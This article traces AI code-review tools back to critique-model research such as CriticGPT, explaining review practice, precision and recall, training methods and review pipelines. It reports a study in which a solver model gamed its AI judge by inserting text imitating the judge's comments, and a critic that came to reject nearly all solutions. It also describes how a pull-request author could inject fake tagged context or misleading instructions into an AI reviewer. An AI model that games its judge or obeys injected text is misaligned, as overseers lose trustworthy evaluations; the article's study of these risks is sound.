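# AI code-review tools and their descent from critique models

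## Code review, pull requests and the idea of a critique model

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Since about 2024, AI review tools have done a growing share of this reading, using a language model to comment on proposed changes automatically. Some of their methods first appeared in AI-safety research, which had a different aim. Researchers trained critique models, which are language models that point out errors in an answer, to help people judge the answer better. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in June 2024 and which looked for bugs in code.

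Review by colleagues is much older than pull requests or critique models. In 1976 the software engineer Michael Fagan formalised the "code inspection", in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Inspections found defects, but they took so much time and scheduling that few organisations kept them up. They gave way to a lighter process in which reviewers use a web tool, at their own desks and at different times, and read only what has changed.

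### One pull request, from opening to merge

Suppose a developer wants a program to wait and try again when a server replies that it has received too many requests. The developer makes a separate copy of the project's code, called a branch, and adds a loop that repeats the request. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the shared code base with a title and a short description of their purpose.

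The hosting site (GitHub is the largest) now displays the diff, the lines that the pull request adds, removes or changes. In most projects it also starts automated tests, which run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Here every test passes, because nobody thought to test what happens when a server rejects a request without specifying how long to wait.

Next, a person reviews the change. The author can ask a particular colleague, or GitHub can automatically ask the "code owners", the people the project lists as responsible for those files. The reviewer sees that the loop could run for ever if the server never gives a waiting time, and comments on that line, proposing a limit on the number of attempts. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three ways to finish a review: comment without giving a verdict, approve, or request changes. This reviewer requests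 changes. The author adds the limit and uploads a new version, the tests run again, and the reviewer reads the new lines and approves.

An approval is a formal sign-off. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a project can block every merge until a set number of people with write or admin permission have approved. Someone can then merge the change into the shared code.

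The most detailed figures on how this works in practice come from Google, where Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analysed the logs of about nine million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016 (*Modern Code Review*, 2018). The median change touched 24 lines, and the median review took less than four hours. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, and over 80% needed at most one round of corrections. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing other people's work. Google was faster than the other companies with comparable figures, so these numbers describe code review that is working well.

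### What human review is for

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. They also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, while 29% suggested making the code tidier or more readable. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that relying on review for quality assurance "may be fraught".

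Sadowski and colleagues found a similar pattern at Google. They surveyed 44 engineers about a change they had recently sent for review. Two reported that the comments had revealed a bug, but all 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable.

They also valued review because it spreads knowledge of the code, so that when a module's author leaves, somebody else has at least read it. One of Google's first employees, who introduced the practice there, told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand; finding bugs was a welcome extra. Newcomers learn the house style from comments on their changes, and reviewers learn what their colleagues are building.

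Review also makes a second person answerable for the change. Managers at Microsoft spoke of "transparency", meaning that nobody should be able to alter the product in secret. Requiring approval enforces this by preventing anyone from adding code alone, and the pull request records who wrote and who approved each change. Software that comments on a diff may well find defects, but it does not become a colleague who remembers the code next year, and an employer cannot hold it accountable.

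All of this depends on the reviewer understanding the change, which was the difficulty that came up most clearly in Bacchelli and Bird's interviews with reviewers. Nine in ten of the programmers they surveyed took longer to review unfamiliar files. Reviewers who knew the files left deeper comments and found subtler faults. Those who had trouble understanding a change read the description, ran the code, wrote to the author or went to the author's desk.

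### Why AI-written code strains the process

Coding agents, AI systems that turn a plain-language instruction into a finished code change, now write a large share of pull requests. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which reports figures from GitHub's annual Octoverse survey of its own platform, agents drafted 110 million of the pull requests opened in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. People and agents together merged 1.3 billion pull requests on GitHub in the twelve months to the end of September, an average of about 108 million a month, so agents alone opened about as many in September as the whole site merged in an average month.

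The 40% is a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. It is a share of pull requests, not lines of code, and it doesn't measure the quality of the changes. The published figures imply that pull requests with no detected agent also rose, from around 90 million in March to around 160 million in September. Some of that rise is presumably undetected agent work.

Nothing comparable is increasing the time available for review. If a developer has three hours a week to review other people's changes and the number of changes doubles, each change gets half the attention or waits twice as long. The changes are not getting simpler either. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports from the same GitHub data that 87% of agent-started pull requests alter more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest. The gap is modest, but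 at Google over 35% of changes altered only one file, and Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes grew larger.

Agent-written code also creates a problem for reviewers that counts of pull requests do not measure. A reviewer who did not understand a change could always ask the author why it was there. When an agent wrote the code, the person who opened the pull request may have typed one sentence and may know little more about the result than the reviewer does. In that case, the reviewer has to understand the change without an author's explanation.

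Companies that sell tools for writing or reviewing code describe the result as a bottleneck. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the launch announcement for its own review tool, Anthropic reports that its code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and that customers complain many pull requests are now skimmed when they need a close reading. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this, but researchers with no product to sell start from the same premise. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 75% for the AI-generated share of new code at Google and treat review as one of the points where the extra volume piles up. GitHub acknowledges in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* that the rapid rise in contributions has strained several open-source communities, and it now lets projects cap the number of pull requests that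 some users may have open at once.

### Scalable oversight and the critique model

AI researchers had met a version of this problem earlier, when training language models. In a common training method, the model produces two or more answers, a person picks the best one, and training adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind people prefer. This works as long as the rater can tell which answer is better. If one program contains a subtle bug but reads smoothly, while the other is correct but clumsy, a rater who misses the bug will prefer the first, and training will reward the model for code that looks right. More ratings do not help if the raters all miss the same mistakes, and the problem gets worse as models improve, because their remaining mistakes are the ones people find hardest to see.

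Scalable oversight is research on helping people supervise AI whose output they cannot reliably check unaided. One proposal is a critique model, a second model that reads an answer and writes down what seems wrong with it. A human rater then reads both the answer and the critique before judging the answer. The idea relies on problems being easier to confirm than to find. Finding a bug in two hundred lines of code may take an hour, while confirming it once someone has pointed to line 140 may take a minute.

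A programmer reviewing an agent's pull request is in much the same position as that rater, and an AI review tool offers much the same help. But the rater's judgement is used to train the model and affects what it does later, whereas the programmer's judgement determines whether this particular code goes into the product.

### Measuring a reviewer

Any reviewer, human or machine, can miss bugs or report bugs that are not there, and each kind of error has its own measure. Suppose a pull request contains ten bugs and a tool posts eight comments. Five of the comments are correct, and each identifies a different bug.

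Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports, here five out of ten, or 50%. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, here five out of eight, or 62.5%. The other three comments are false alarms, also commonly called "hallucinated bugs" when the reviewer is a language model. These figures assume that the five correct comments name different bugs. If two of them described the same bug, precision would stay at 62.5% but recall would drop to 40%.

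Improving one of the two measures tends to worsen the other. If the tool had posted only its four highest-confidence comments, and all four had been right, its precision would have been 100% and its recall 40%. A tool that flags every suspicious line will catch more bugs but waste more of its readers' time. A single figure for "accuracy" therefore reveals little about a review tool, and a vendor can improve either precision or recall by giving up some of the other. Recall is also much harder to measure, because it requires a full list of the bugs in the code, including those nobody has found.

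Nitpicks are comments that are correct but too minor to be worth the reader's time. Suppose the same tool adds a ninth comment, correctly pointing out a misspelt variable name. Few people would call that a bug. If the person scoring the tool counts it as a real problem, precision rises to six out of nine, about 67%. If only bugs count, precision falls to five out of nine, about 56%. This scoring decision alone changes the tool's precision, which is one reason published figures for different products are so hard to compare.

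### The main products

The tools that come up most often reached the market within about three years of one another:

- CodeRabbit, from a start-up founded in 2023, was on sale by 2024.
- Greptile, also from a start-up of the same name, followed in 2024.
- GitHub Copilot code review became generally available in April 2025. More than a million developers had tried it in just over a month of public preview, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available*.
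- Cursor Bugbot, from the company behind the Cursor code editor, appeared in June 2025.
- OpenAI added code review to Codex, its coding agent, in September 2025.
- Anthropic released Code Review in March 2026 as a preview for business customers. At launch it could not approve pull requests, a decision that Anthropic called "still a human call"; several tools have since gained that power.

By March 2026 Copilot was doing more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations were running it automatically on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Usage had grown tenfold in under a year. The figures don't show how many of those pull requests a person also read. Copilot may not be the market leader, either. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, which ranks automated accounts by activity, shows CodeRabbit in first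 place for pull-request reviews since mid-2025, ahead of Copilot, with the Google, OpenAI and Cursor tools changing order below them. The two counts may cover different repositories, since GitHub has access to the private ones, where companies keep most of their code, and outsiders do not.

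## How CriticGPT was trained and what it found

CriticGPT had a predecessor that criticised summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to read a passage and a short summary of some aspect of it, then describe what was wrong with the summary. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. The models learned by imitating critiques that people had written.

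To test whether such critiques helped, the researchers asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for labellers working alone.

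To test whether assisted labellers listed more flaws only because they believed whatever the model told them, Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and record what it was. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with critiques. The summary writers also checked every point on the labellers' lists and judged a similar share valid with assistance (71%) as without (73%). The largest increase was in minor flaws, but assisted labellers also found a greater number of serious ones.

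The models were better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at explaining how. The researchers generated pairs of summaries and chose between them using either the model's estimate of whether each contained a flaw or the severity of the flaws described in its critiques. Choosing by the estimates produced better summaries, and the difference did not shrink with larger models. A person reading a model's critiques could therefore remain unaware of a problem the model had detected.

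Summaries were also an easy test, since a person could judge one in about ten minutes, and OpenAI had far harder tasks in mind. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI looked forward to assistants that would do all the mental work of evaluation and leave people to state their preferences. Saunders and colleagues suggested moving to harder tasks with more objective answers, including programming.

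### What a critique looked like

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that criticised code written by ChatGPT. Given a question and an answer, it produced a list of comments, each attached to a quotation from the answer. The layout resembles a GitHub review, but the comments were meant for the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training.

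In their main example, the task is to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". The task comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a user study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

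ChatGPT's solution worked out the full path of the requested file and used Python's `startswith()` to check that the path began with "/safedir". The check correctly accepts "/safedir/report.txt" and rejects "/home/report.txt". But it also accepts "/safedir_private/passwords.txt", which is in a different directory. Anyone who can choose the path can therefore read files from any directory whose path starts with "/safedir".

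CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and described this problem. It also mentioned symbolic links, which are directory entries that redirect elsewhere, so a link inside "/safedir" can lead outside it. It recommended `os.path.commonpath()`, which compares paths one directory at a time, or "a more robust method".

The bug was real, and experts have made the same mistake. OpenStack's *More accurately match paths in safe path example* records that the open-source cloud-computing project had a `startswith()` check in its security guidance until someone reported the error. CriticGPT's remedy was only half right. Switching to `commonpath()` fixes the problem of similar names but does not follow symbolic links. The corrected code in OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* first resolves any links with `realpath()`, then compares the directories.

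CriticGPT's critique of the same program also included two weak complaints. One was that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for a function that could write. The other was that printing an error message might expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that these comments overstated the severity of the issues. A contractor reading the critique would have found both complaints written in the same urgent tone as the one serious vulnerability.

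### Planting bugs and ranking critiques

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method it had used for ChatGPT, in which a model learns from people's comparisons of outputs. Raters had to tell good critiques from bad ones, but they often disagreed when the critiques were of ordinary ChatGPT answers. Many of those answers contained no serious bug, some critiques made obscure claims that were hard to check, and a rater could easily overlook a bug that all the critiques had also missed.

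The researchers' solution was to plant bugs, a step they called tampering. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as though they had just caught it in code review. In one of the paper's illustrations, ChatGPT wrote a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists, and the contractor replaced its one working line with `[[]] * n`. The result looks identical when printed, but it contains the same list *n* times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

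The contractor then ran an existing critic on the altered code three times. If the critic found the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to try a harder one. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. The team twice gave contractors a newer critic to test against. Judging from the paper's totals, the training data included about 7,300 altered answers and about 5,700 unaltered ones.

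The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code: three written by models and the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it identified the planted bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Knowing where the bug was made the comparison much easier, and raters agreed with one another more often than they did on unaltered code.

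OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how highly a contractor would rank a critique. The reward model could score far more critiques than people had time to read. In the last stage of training, CriticGPT wrote critiques, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted CriticGPT in small steps to produce critiques with higher scores.

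McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without planted bugs, using only comparisons of unaltered code. In automated tests, with GPT-4 replacing the human raters, these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspected that disagreement among the contractors had produced a poor reward model.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

With training alone, the critic made few false claims, but its critiques were short and left out real problems. To get longer critiques without retraining, the researchers added Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that generates many critiques of the same answer and picks one.

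The "force" is simple. Every comment in a critique starts with a marker that opens a quotation from the code. The procedure inserts this marker itself, so that the model has to choose a passage and find something to say about it. It then runs as follows:

1. Insert the marker and let the model continue in four different ways.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
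3. Remove any closing remarks from those two, insert the marker again, and generate four continuations of each, which gives eight longer critiques. Keep the best two.
4. Repeat the third step twice more.

This yields 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques for each answer. The procedure then chooses the one with the highest value of

`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER * num_highlights`

where `rm_score` is the reward model's score, `num_highlights` is the number of passages the critique quotes, and `LENGTH_MODIFIER` is a number that the researchers set in advance to reward longer critiques.

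Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes four and scores 0.7. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one does. The reward score still matters, because a long critique full of doubtful claims would score too low for its length to make up the difference.

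McAleese and colleagues tried four search settings, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages per critique. Settings that caught more problems also produced more nitpicks and false alarms. The search thus let OpenAI adjust the balance between recall and precision after training. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. For most of their results, they used the one that averaged four passages.

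When the researchers applied the search to ordinary ChatGPT, using the same reward model, the critiques became more thorough but never reached CriticGPT's precision.

### CriticGPT against contractors and ChatGPT

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing their source.

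On natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's in 63% of comparisons. These errors came from answers in ChatGPT's ordinary training data in which an earlier rater had already noticed a problem. On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critique more than 80% of the time, and it caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did.

Both sets of bugs were biased tests. A person had already spotted the natural errors, so they were easier for people to find than ChatGPT's errors in general. The planted bugs were harder and more severe, but CriticGPT had trained on bugs of that kind. The gap between 63% and 80% probably reflects both differences.

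OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on natural errors. This figure is easy to confuse with the earlier 63%, because the paper gives 62.7% for the comparison with ChatGPT and 62.8% for the one with human critiques. So ChatGPT, with suitable instructions but no special training, was already a respectable critic. Like CriticGPT, it caught more planted bugs than the contractors did.

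The contractors did poorly for several reasons. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and saw mainly that people working alone made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the particular Python library involved, and some of the planted bugs were very hard. The researchers were certain that some people could beat the models. These contractors were reviewing a stranger's short program, whereas the reviewers who left the best comments at Microsoft already knew the files.

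McAleese and colleagues also trained critics of several sizes and extrapolated the trend for ordinary ChatGPT to estimate how much the specialised training helped. To miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. They called the extrapolation naive, and the estimate applies only to planted bugs. On natural errors, CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than ChatGPT. It had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and it had received less training than the production version of ChatGPT. It had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources.

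The researchers also revisited the difference between detecting a flaw and explaining it. They trained separate models to judge only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. At least for code, asking for an explanation sometimes revealed a bug that a yes-or-no verdict had missed.

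### The "flawless" answers

In one experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most had nothing to do with code, so they were well outside CriticGPT's training. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

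The 24% covers only the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so it does not mean that 24% of all the "flawless" answers had serious problems, or that CriticGPT made people four times as good at finding them. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share as the unaided raters found. It would still have been useful, because people could have found that many bad answers by rereading only a quarter of the total. Some reviewers may also have lowered their ratings because a critique was persuasive, and the comparison cannot separate that effect from better detection.

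Even so, some of the answers ChatGPT was being trained to produce contained serious errors, and the people who checked those answers had rated them flawless.

### People working with the critic

To study people working with CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in. The contractors could keep, delete or reword its comments and add their own. They mostly kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added new ones.

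Contractors using CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, meaning that their critiques were less likely to omit a clear and severe problem. These critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks. Contractors working alone still produced the fewest of both, so using the critic made people more thorough but also led them to report more problems that did not exist.

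Adjusting the search could make CriticGPT's critiques more precise only by making them less thorough. When a person removed CriticGPT's bad comments, the resulting critiques had fewer spurious claims than equally thorough critiques from CriticGPT alone.

OpenAI's announcement summarised this by saying that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is again a preference rate. Raters preferred the assisted contractor's critique to the unassisted contractor's in 60.4% of comparisons, which does not mean that assisted people found 60% more bugs. Raters preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unassisted contractors slightly more often, in 62.8% of comparisons. The difference between the two rates is well within the margin of error, so raters did not clearly favour assisted contractors over CriticGPT alone.

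Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, considered it a shortcoming that CriticGPT had not enabled the human-AI team to outperform the AI alone. Their own human-AI team did so on a different task, checking facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. They kept its verdict where its confidence was high and sent the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

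Jain and colleagues' raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence as well as the evidence. CriticGPT's setup was closer to this than to showing evidence alone, since contractors started with a form that already contained the critic's conclusions. The two tasks differ too much to show that a different form would have helped CriticGPT's contractors, but the comparison makes it reasonable to suspect so. Showing only the evidence also stopped improving the raters' accuracy as they gained practice.

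### Limits and open questions

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained programs. The tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), perhaps 40 lines of code. That is longer than the median change at Google, so length alone would not have prevented CriticGPT from being used in ordinary code review. But a change at Google is part of an enormous code base, and CriticGPT saw only the question and the answer. It could not open other files or see where else a function was used. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines, which can be hard to point to or explain. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", though it had shaped their methods.

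CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT did, but McAleese and colleagues still described the rate as "quite high". They acknowledged that in another of their samples, where CriticGPT criticised a short encryption program written by a participant in Perry and colleagues' study, at least one of its comments described a bug that did not exist. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading such comments.

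The planted bugs were another weakness, because people do not make the same mistakes as language models. McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to insert the bugs instead, hoping they would look more like ChatGPT's own errors. Other researchers have since trained models both to create and to repair bugs, but the bugs were not always realistic. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), simple instructions led the model to make superficial one-line changes that taught it little. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that bugs became unrealistic when they only had to make a test fail, and proposed tying them to collections of reference bugs.

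The largest gap was that McAleese and colleagues never tested whether CriticGPT led to better models, which was the purpose of the project. They did not train a model on ratings that people had made with CriticGPT's help, because comparing models trained on ratings made with and without critiques would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that a critic may have consistent biases and that a model trained on the resulting ratings could learn to satisfy them.

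The researchers ran one direct test of people's judgement, and critiques did not help significantly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code. The critiques came from an early critic without the search. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to obtain a correct solution. The critic used far less computation to write a single critique, and it usually could not find the flaw in the incorrect solution.

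Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later tested critics with AI judges instead of people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they found that on code and logic problems, a critic improved the judge's verdicts only if it was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. This fits CriticGPT's record. It helped contractors with short programs in which it caught more bugs than they did, but not with competition problems that were too hard for it.

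Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) came closer to the experiment that OpenAI had not run. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker language model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers approved, for example by inserting text that imitated the judge's comments. When they trained the same model to act as a critic as well, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers instead of a judge.

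This only partly supports OpenAI's assumption, because math problems have definite answers and no person did any of the judging. In early runs, the critic wrote at such length that the judge sided with it on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, so the researchers imposed a word limit. Even then, the critic learned to raise minor objections to ambiguous wording in the problems, and by late in training it rarely accepted a solution as correct.

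## How an AI review tool examines a pull request

The language model inside a commercial review tool does a job similar to CriticGPT's, but a pull request does not contain everything the model needs. Other software has to start the review, find the code that the change affects, discard weak findings and attach the rest to the right lines. Most tools follow roughly these steps, though some combine a few.

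| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event, such as a new pull request | A review of a chosen depth |
| Context | The diff | The diff plus related code, issues, past reviews and team rules |
| Search | The diff and its context | Candidate bugs |
| Checking | Candidate bugs | The candidates that hold up |
| Merging | Those candidates, with repeats | One entry per bug |
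| Ranking | One entry per bug | Entries labelled by severity |
| Posting | Labelled entries | Comments on the pull request |
| Fixing | A comment | A proposed code change |

Vendors tend to describe their tools briefly. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has published far more detail about a system it built for its own engineers after finding commercial tools too inflexible. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) covers 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests in one month.

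### Starting the review

Codex reviews a pull request when its author marks it as ready or when someone writes "@codex review" in a comment, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). Anthropic's tool lets each project choose one review per pull request, a review after every push (each time the author uploads more changes), or reviews only on request. The tool's documentation, *Code Review*, warns that reviewing every push multiplies the cost. At Cloudflare, the average pull request went through 2.7 reviews.

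Sometimes no review takes place, and the developer may not notice. AInauten's *Copilot code review*, citing a GitHub announcement, reports that Copilot used to skip automatic review requests on pull requests that bots had opened, so some agent-written changes missed a check that human-written ones got. When one of Anthropic's reviews crashes or times out, the tool records a "neutral" result, which does not block the merge, and does not retry automatically. The result's title mentions the error, but a developer who looks only for comments on the code will see none, much as after a clean review.

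Before any model reads a change, Cloudflare's system removes files that people rarely write by hand, such as lists of exact library versions and compressed copies of scripts. It keeps database migrations, which change how a database organises its data, because they need review even though tools often label them as generated code.

The system then sets the depth of the review, mostly by the size of the change. A change of up to ten lines normally gets a coordinating agent and one general reviewer. Changes of up to a hundred lines get four agents, and larger ones get seven or more. A change gets the full set of agents if it touches any file whose path suggests security, such as one in a folder called "auth". Anthropic also gives trivial changes a lighter review.

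The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, though. Anthropic's launch post described a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service. Anthropic's tool flagged the change as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem. Under Cloudflare's rules, a change like that would get the lightest review unless its file path looked security-related.

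### Gathering context

The simplest tool gives a language model the diff and asks it to find bugs. Cloudflare tried this first and got vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. A diff usually shows only a few unchanged lines around each edit, so a model can easily conclude that code is missing when it is just outside the diff.

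An agentic reviewer can look for the missing code, for example by searching the repository (the project's full collection of files) for every place that calls a changed function and opening those files. Copilot gained this ability for all paying users on 5 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). It also reads linked issues, the written requests or bug reports that explain the reason for the change. Code that looks reasonable by itself may still fail to meet the request or fix the bug.

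Since July 2026, teams have been able to give Copilot's reviews read-only access to issue trackers and documentation systems outside GitHub (GitHub, 2026). Review tools can also use information from earlier reviews. Copilot can reuse a pattern it flagged in one part of a project when it reviews another, and Bugbot lets developers save a correction for future runs by writing "@cursor remember", though a mistaken correction would persist too.

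Teams can also write their rules down. AGENTS.md is a text file of project instructions for AI agents, and Copilot's reviewer has read the one at the top level of a repository since June 2026, according to GitHub (2026). Anthropic's tool reads general project instructions from CLAUDE.md and treats new violations of them as minor by default. It also gives every agent REVIEW.md, a file of instructions only for reviews, as its highest-priority guidance. A team might use REVIEW.md to require that every database query be limited to one customer's data, or to stop comments on formatting that automated checks already cover.

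These files go out of date. If a team switches testing libraries and forgets to update its AGENTS.md, agents will keep following the old instructions. Cloudflare found this common enough to build a separate reviewer that looks for large changes with no matching update to the file. Long files cause trouble too. Anthropic warns that a long REVIEW.md dilutes the most important rules.

Anything the model reads can influence it, including text from the pull request's author. Cloudflare's system puts the pull request's description, comments and other details between labelled tags. An author could type a closing tag into the description and follow it with false information about the project, which the model might treat as coming from the system. Cloudflare removes such tags, but an author can still write a misleading instruction in plain English.

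An AI reviewer with access to the whole repository still lacks some of the information a colleague would have. In a talk on OpenAI's tool, Trębacz said that it often has no access to the developer's intentions or the full environment in which the program runs, and has to make "calculated guesses". Cloudflare's AI reviewers lack information about why a system is designed the way it is. They can flag a change to how other programs communicate with a service, but they cannot confirm that all those programs have been updated to match.

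### The TrueNAS encryption-key bug

Anthropic's launch post describes a pull request that reorganised some of the encryption code in TrueNAS, an operating system for storage servers. The review tool reported a bug that predated the pull request, in adjacent code, where a type mismatch was silently wiping the cache of encryption keys every time the system synchronised it.

A type mismatch occurs when two parts of a program treat the same information as different kinds of data. Suppose one file caches each key under a disk number stored as text, such as "42". A clean-up routine in another file makes a list of existing disks, stored as numbers such as 42, and deletes every key whose label is not on the list. In Python, the text "42" does not equal the number 42, so the routine deletes every key and empties the cache. No error message appears, and each file looks sensible by itself.

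Suppose a pull request tidies up the first file. The diff shows the edited lines and their immediate surroundings, but not the clean-up routine. To find the bug, a reviewer has to notice that something else uses the stored keys, open that file, work out what kind of data its list contains, and compare that with the labels in the first file. A reviewer who read only the diff could find the bug only if the displayed lines included both halves of the mismatch. In the real case, Anthropic thought that a human reviewer scanning the change would not immediately have looked for the bug either.

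A stored key can be lost permanently. In *Datasets no longer decrypted on boot*, a thread on the TrueNAS forum, a user's encrypted data no longer unlocked at start-up. Another user suspected that a daily clean-up in the middleware had deleted the key because the data had been renamed, and saw no way to recover it without an older backup. Nothing connects that incident to the bug in Anthropic's example, and a cache can sometimes be refilled from another copy. But a reviewer who found code deleting keys by mistake would have good reason to report the bug, whoever wrote the code.

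Anthropic described the authentication bug as easy to read past in the diff but obvious once someone pointed it out, so a careful reader might have caught it without opening another file. Wider access to the code helps more with bugs like the one in TrueNAS than with bugs that are visible in the diff but overlooked by a hurried reviewer.

### OpenAI's comparison

Vendors choose their launch examples, so the TrueNAS case does not show how often wider reading helps. OpenAI ran a more systematic comparison in which models reviewed recent commits (saved sets of changes) from popular open-source projects, and experienced software engineers judged whether each comment was correct and important.

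With only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when they gave it access to the repository and let it run code. GPT-5-Codex, a version with specific training in code review, did better still.

An improvement in both recall and precision suggests that the extra information made the model a better reviewer, rather than just changing how often it comments. This is probably because reading another file can either confirm a suspected bug or rule it out. For example, a model may report a possible crash when a function uses a value without checking it. The file that calls the function may show that the value has already been checked, or that it never is.

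The comparison does not show how much repository access and the ability to run code each contributed, because GPT-5 gained both together. The engineers were also judging comments on other people's projects, which Trębacz said in the talk was very hard even for experienced engineers. She recalled dismissing a comment on her own code, then discovering after an hour's work that Codex was right. Some of the comments that the engineers marked as wrong may have been correct.

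### Searching for bugs

The first version of Cursor's Bugbot relied on repetition. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on Cursor's user forum, quotes the company's description of the process, which ran as follows:

1. Make eight separate passes over the diff at the same time, each with its parts in a different random order.
2. Group findings that seem to describe the same bug.
3. Drop any bug that only one pass found.
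4. Merge each group into a single clear description.
5. Remove unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings and errors in documentation.
6. Send the remaining bugs to a validator, a model that looks for false alarms.
7. Remove bugs that Bugbot had already posted after earlier runs.

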